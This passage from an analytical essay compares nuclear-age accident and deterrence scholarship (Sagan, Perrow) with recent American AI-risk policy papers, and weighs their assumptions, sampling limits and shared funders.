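In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met in Washington to discuss what the nuclear age could teach about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they found the comparison between the two technologies useful but incomplete. Governments built nuclear weapons and controlled them tightly, whereas private companies are developing AI, and the danger from AI is harder to define. The participants doubted that the international system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons could be copied for AI.

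In a paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace comes closest to Sagan. He writes that "the bomb matters, but so do organizations", and attributes some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age to misperception, poor communication and organizational failings. He wants attention to safety culture as well as technology, and recommends something like the American programme that vets people who work with nuclear weapons, though he admits that it has had lapses. Panda mentions decades of debate about the spread of nuclear weapons without naming Sagan or Waltz.

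Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more optimistic in a second paper. He thinks AI could help prevent mistakes like the air force's mishandling of nuclear weapons in 2007. He also thinks AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms to warning systems, since they are already highly automated. But he does not assume that every state will use AI sensibly. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system that could allow a nuclear launch without further orders from its leaders. Long attributes this to distrust between Soviet civilians and soldiers and the lack of a clear successor to the leader. He suggests that similar governments might be tempted to let AI make the launch decision.

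The participants also valued delay. One speaker argued that slow human communication can calm a nuclear crisis, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that faster systems may leave too little time for correction. This is Perrow's point about tight coupling, though the report does not attribute it to him. The report also recommends barriers to keep AI tools from gradually moving from routine support into more dangerous decisions without a new review.

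### Is there a pattern?

One might expect American analysts to see companies as fallible organizations and rival states as rational opponents. The table compares the nine works. Italics mark assumptions the reader must infer.

| Work | Who acts? | What prevents accidents? | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig for CNAS, 2018 | Armed forces that sometimes lose control | Nothing reliably, though good design limits harm | Nuclear weapons, aviation, computer networks | Plan for failure; help opponents keep control |
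| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | *States as single actors* | Fear of sabotage, *if leaders know the risks* | Cold War history; scenarios | Credible threats; transparency |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | *Organizations that may mishandle warnings* | Detection, practice and safety culture | Signs of dangerous abilities; gaps in existing plans | Exercises; compulsory reporting |
| CNAS, 2025 | Companies with the wrong incentives; agencies that must cooperate | A well-informed government | Expert warnings; nuclear accidents | Technical staff; emergency plans; reviews |
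| Federation of American Scientists, March 2026 | States and organizations, depending on the author | Reliable staff, safety culture and time to think | Nuclear history; expert discussion | Limits on AI in nuclear decisions; special tests |
| Jackson, July 2026 | *Firms and nations as single competitors* | Nothing completely | Perrow; recent incidents; scenarios | Resilience; looser coupling |
| Scanlon and Egan for CNAS, July 2026 | Companies that race and monitor poorly | Better science and outside oversight | Hugging Face; model tests | Compulsory reporting; more public money |
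| Siskind in The National Interest, August 2026 | People at a company who make choices | *Responsible decisions* | Hugging Face | Federal oversight |
| Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026 | *A society that learns from failure* | Nothing completely | Hugging Face; the Morris worm; Perrow | Response teams instead of bans |

The expected pattern appears only in part. Jackson treats rival states as single actors, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The same assumption appears in a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, which argues that belief in an AI race could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems. Pessimism about accidents therefore doesn't require examining what happens inside a state. But Danzig considers rivals' safety standards, and Long attributes a Soviet decision to Soviet politics.

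The pattern is weaker for companies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* explains their behaviour mostly by incentives, and Siskind by individual choices. Analysts also apply organizational ideas to their own government. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the American military's excessive hopes for new weapons to bounded rationality, competition between the services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. In *Machine Failing*, Ding cites Sagan and examines how the American military buys software.

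Analysts' assumptions seem to depend more on the problem they want to solve than on the kind of actor they study. An analyst who wants to influence a rival state can threaten or bargain only with its leaders, so it is convenient to treat the state as one person. Preventing the next accident at home requires asking who saw the warning. Both simplifications can be reasonable, but a strategy of sabotage requires understanding both the leaders and the people who work under them, because a rival's leaders may not know what their own engineers are doing.

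This sample can suggest such a pattern but not establish it. Three of the five works that discuss rival states most treat them mainly as single actors. Even with a random sample of five, the true share among all such works could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. These five are not random, since all come from American publishers and deal with deterrence or accidents. Three of the nine works in the table come from one think tank, and three responded to the same break-in within a month of OpenAI's announcement.

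Some of these works also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for *Technology Roulette* and later gave the Center for a New American Security another $400,352 so that Danzig could spread its ideas. It also supports the RAND centre that published Jackson's paper. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the nuclear roundtable. RAND says that donors do not influence its research, and nothing here suggests otherwise. But funders can affect which questions analysts study, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones.

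Jackson and the Foundation for American Innovation both use Perrow to predict accidents, but neither mentions Sagan, who explained why organizations often fail to learn from them. The omission matters even in a small sample, because Jackson recommends credible investigations after an incident and the Foundation for American Innovation expects failures to mobilise society. Sagan would have asked who might lose a job, a budget or a reputation if the investigators found the real cause. The founding of CERT shows that an accident can lead to a lasting improvement, but NORAD had a second false alarm from an exercise tape 17 years after the first.
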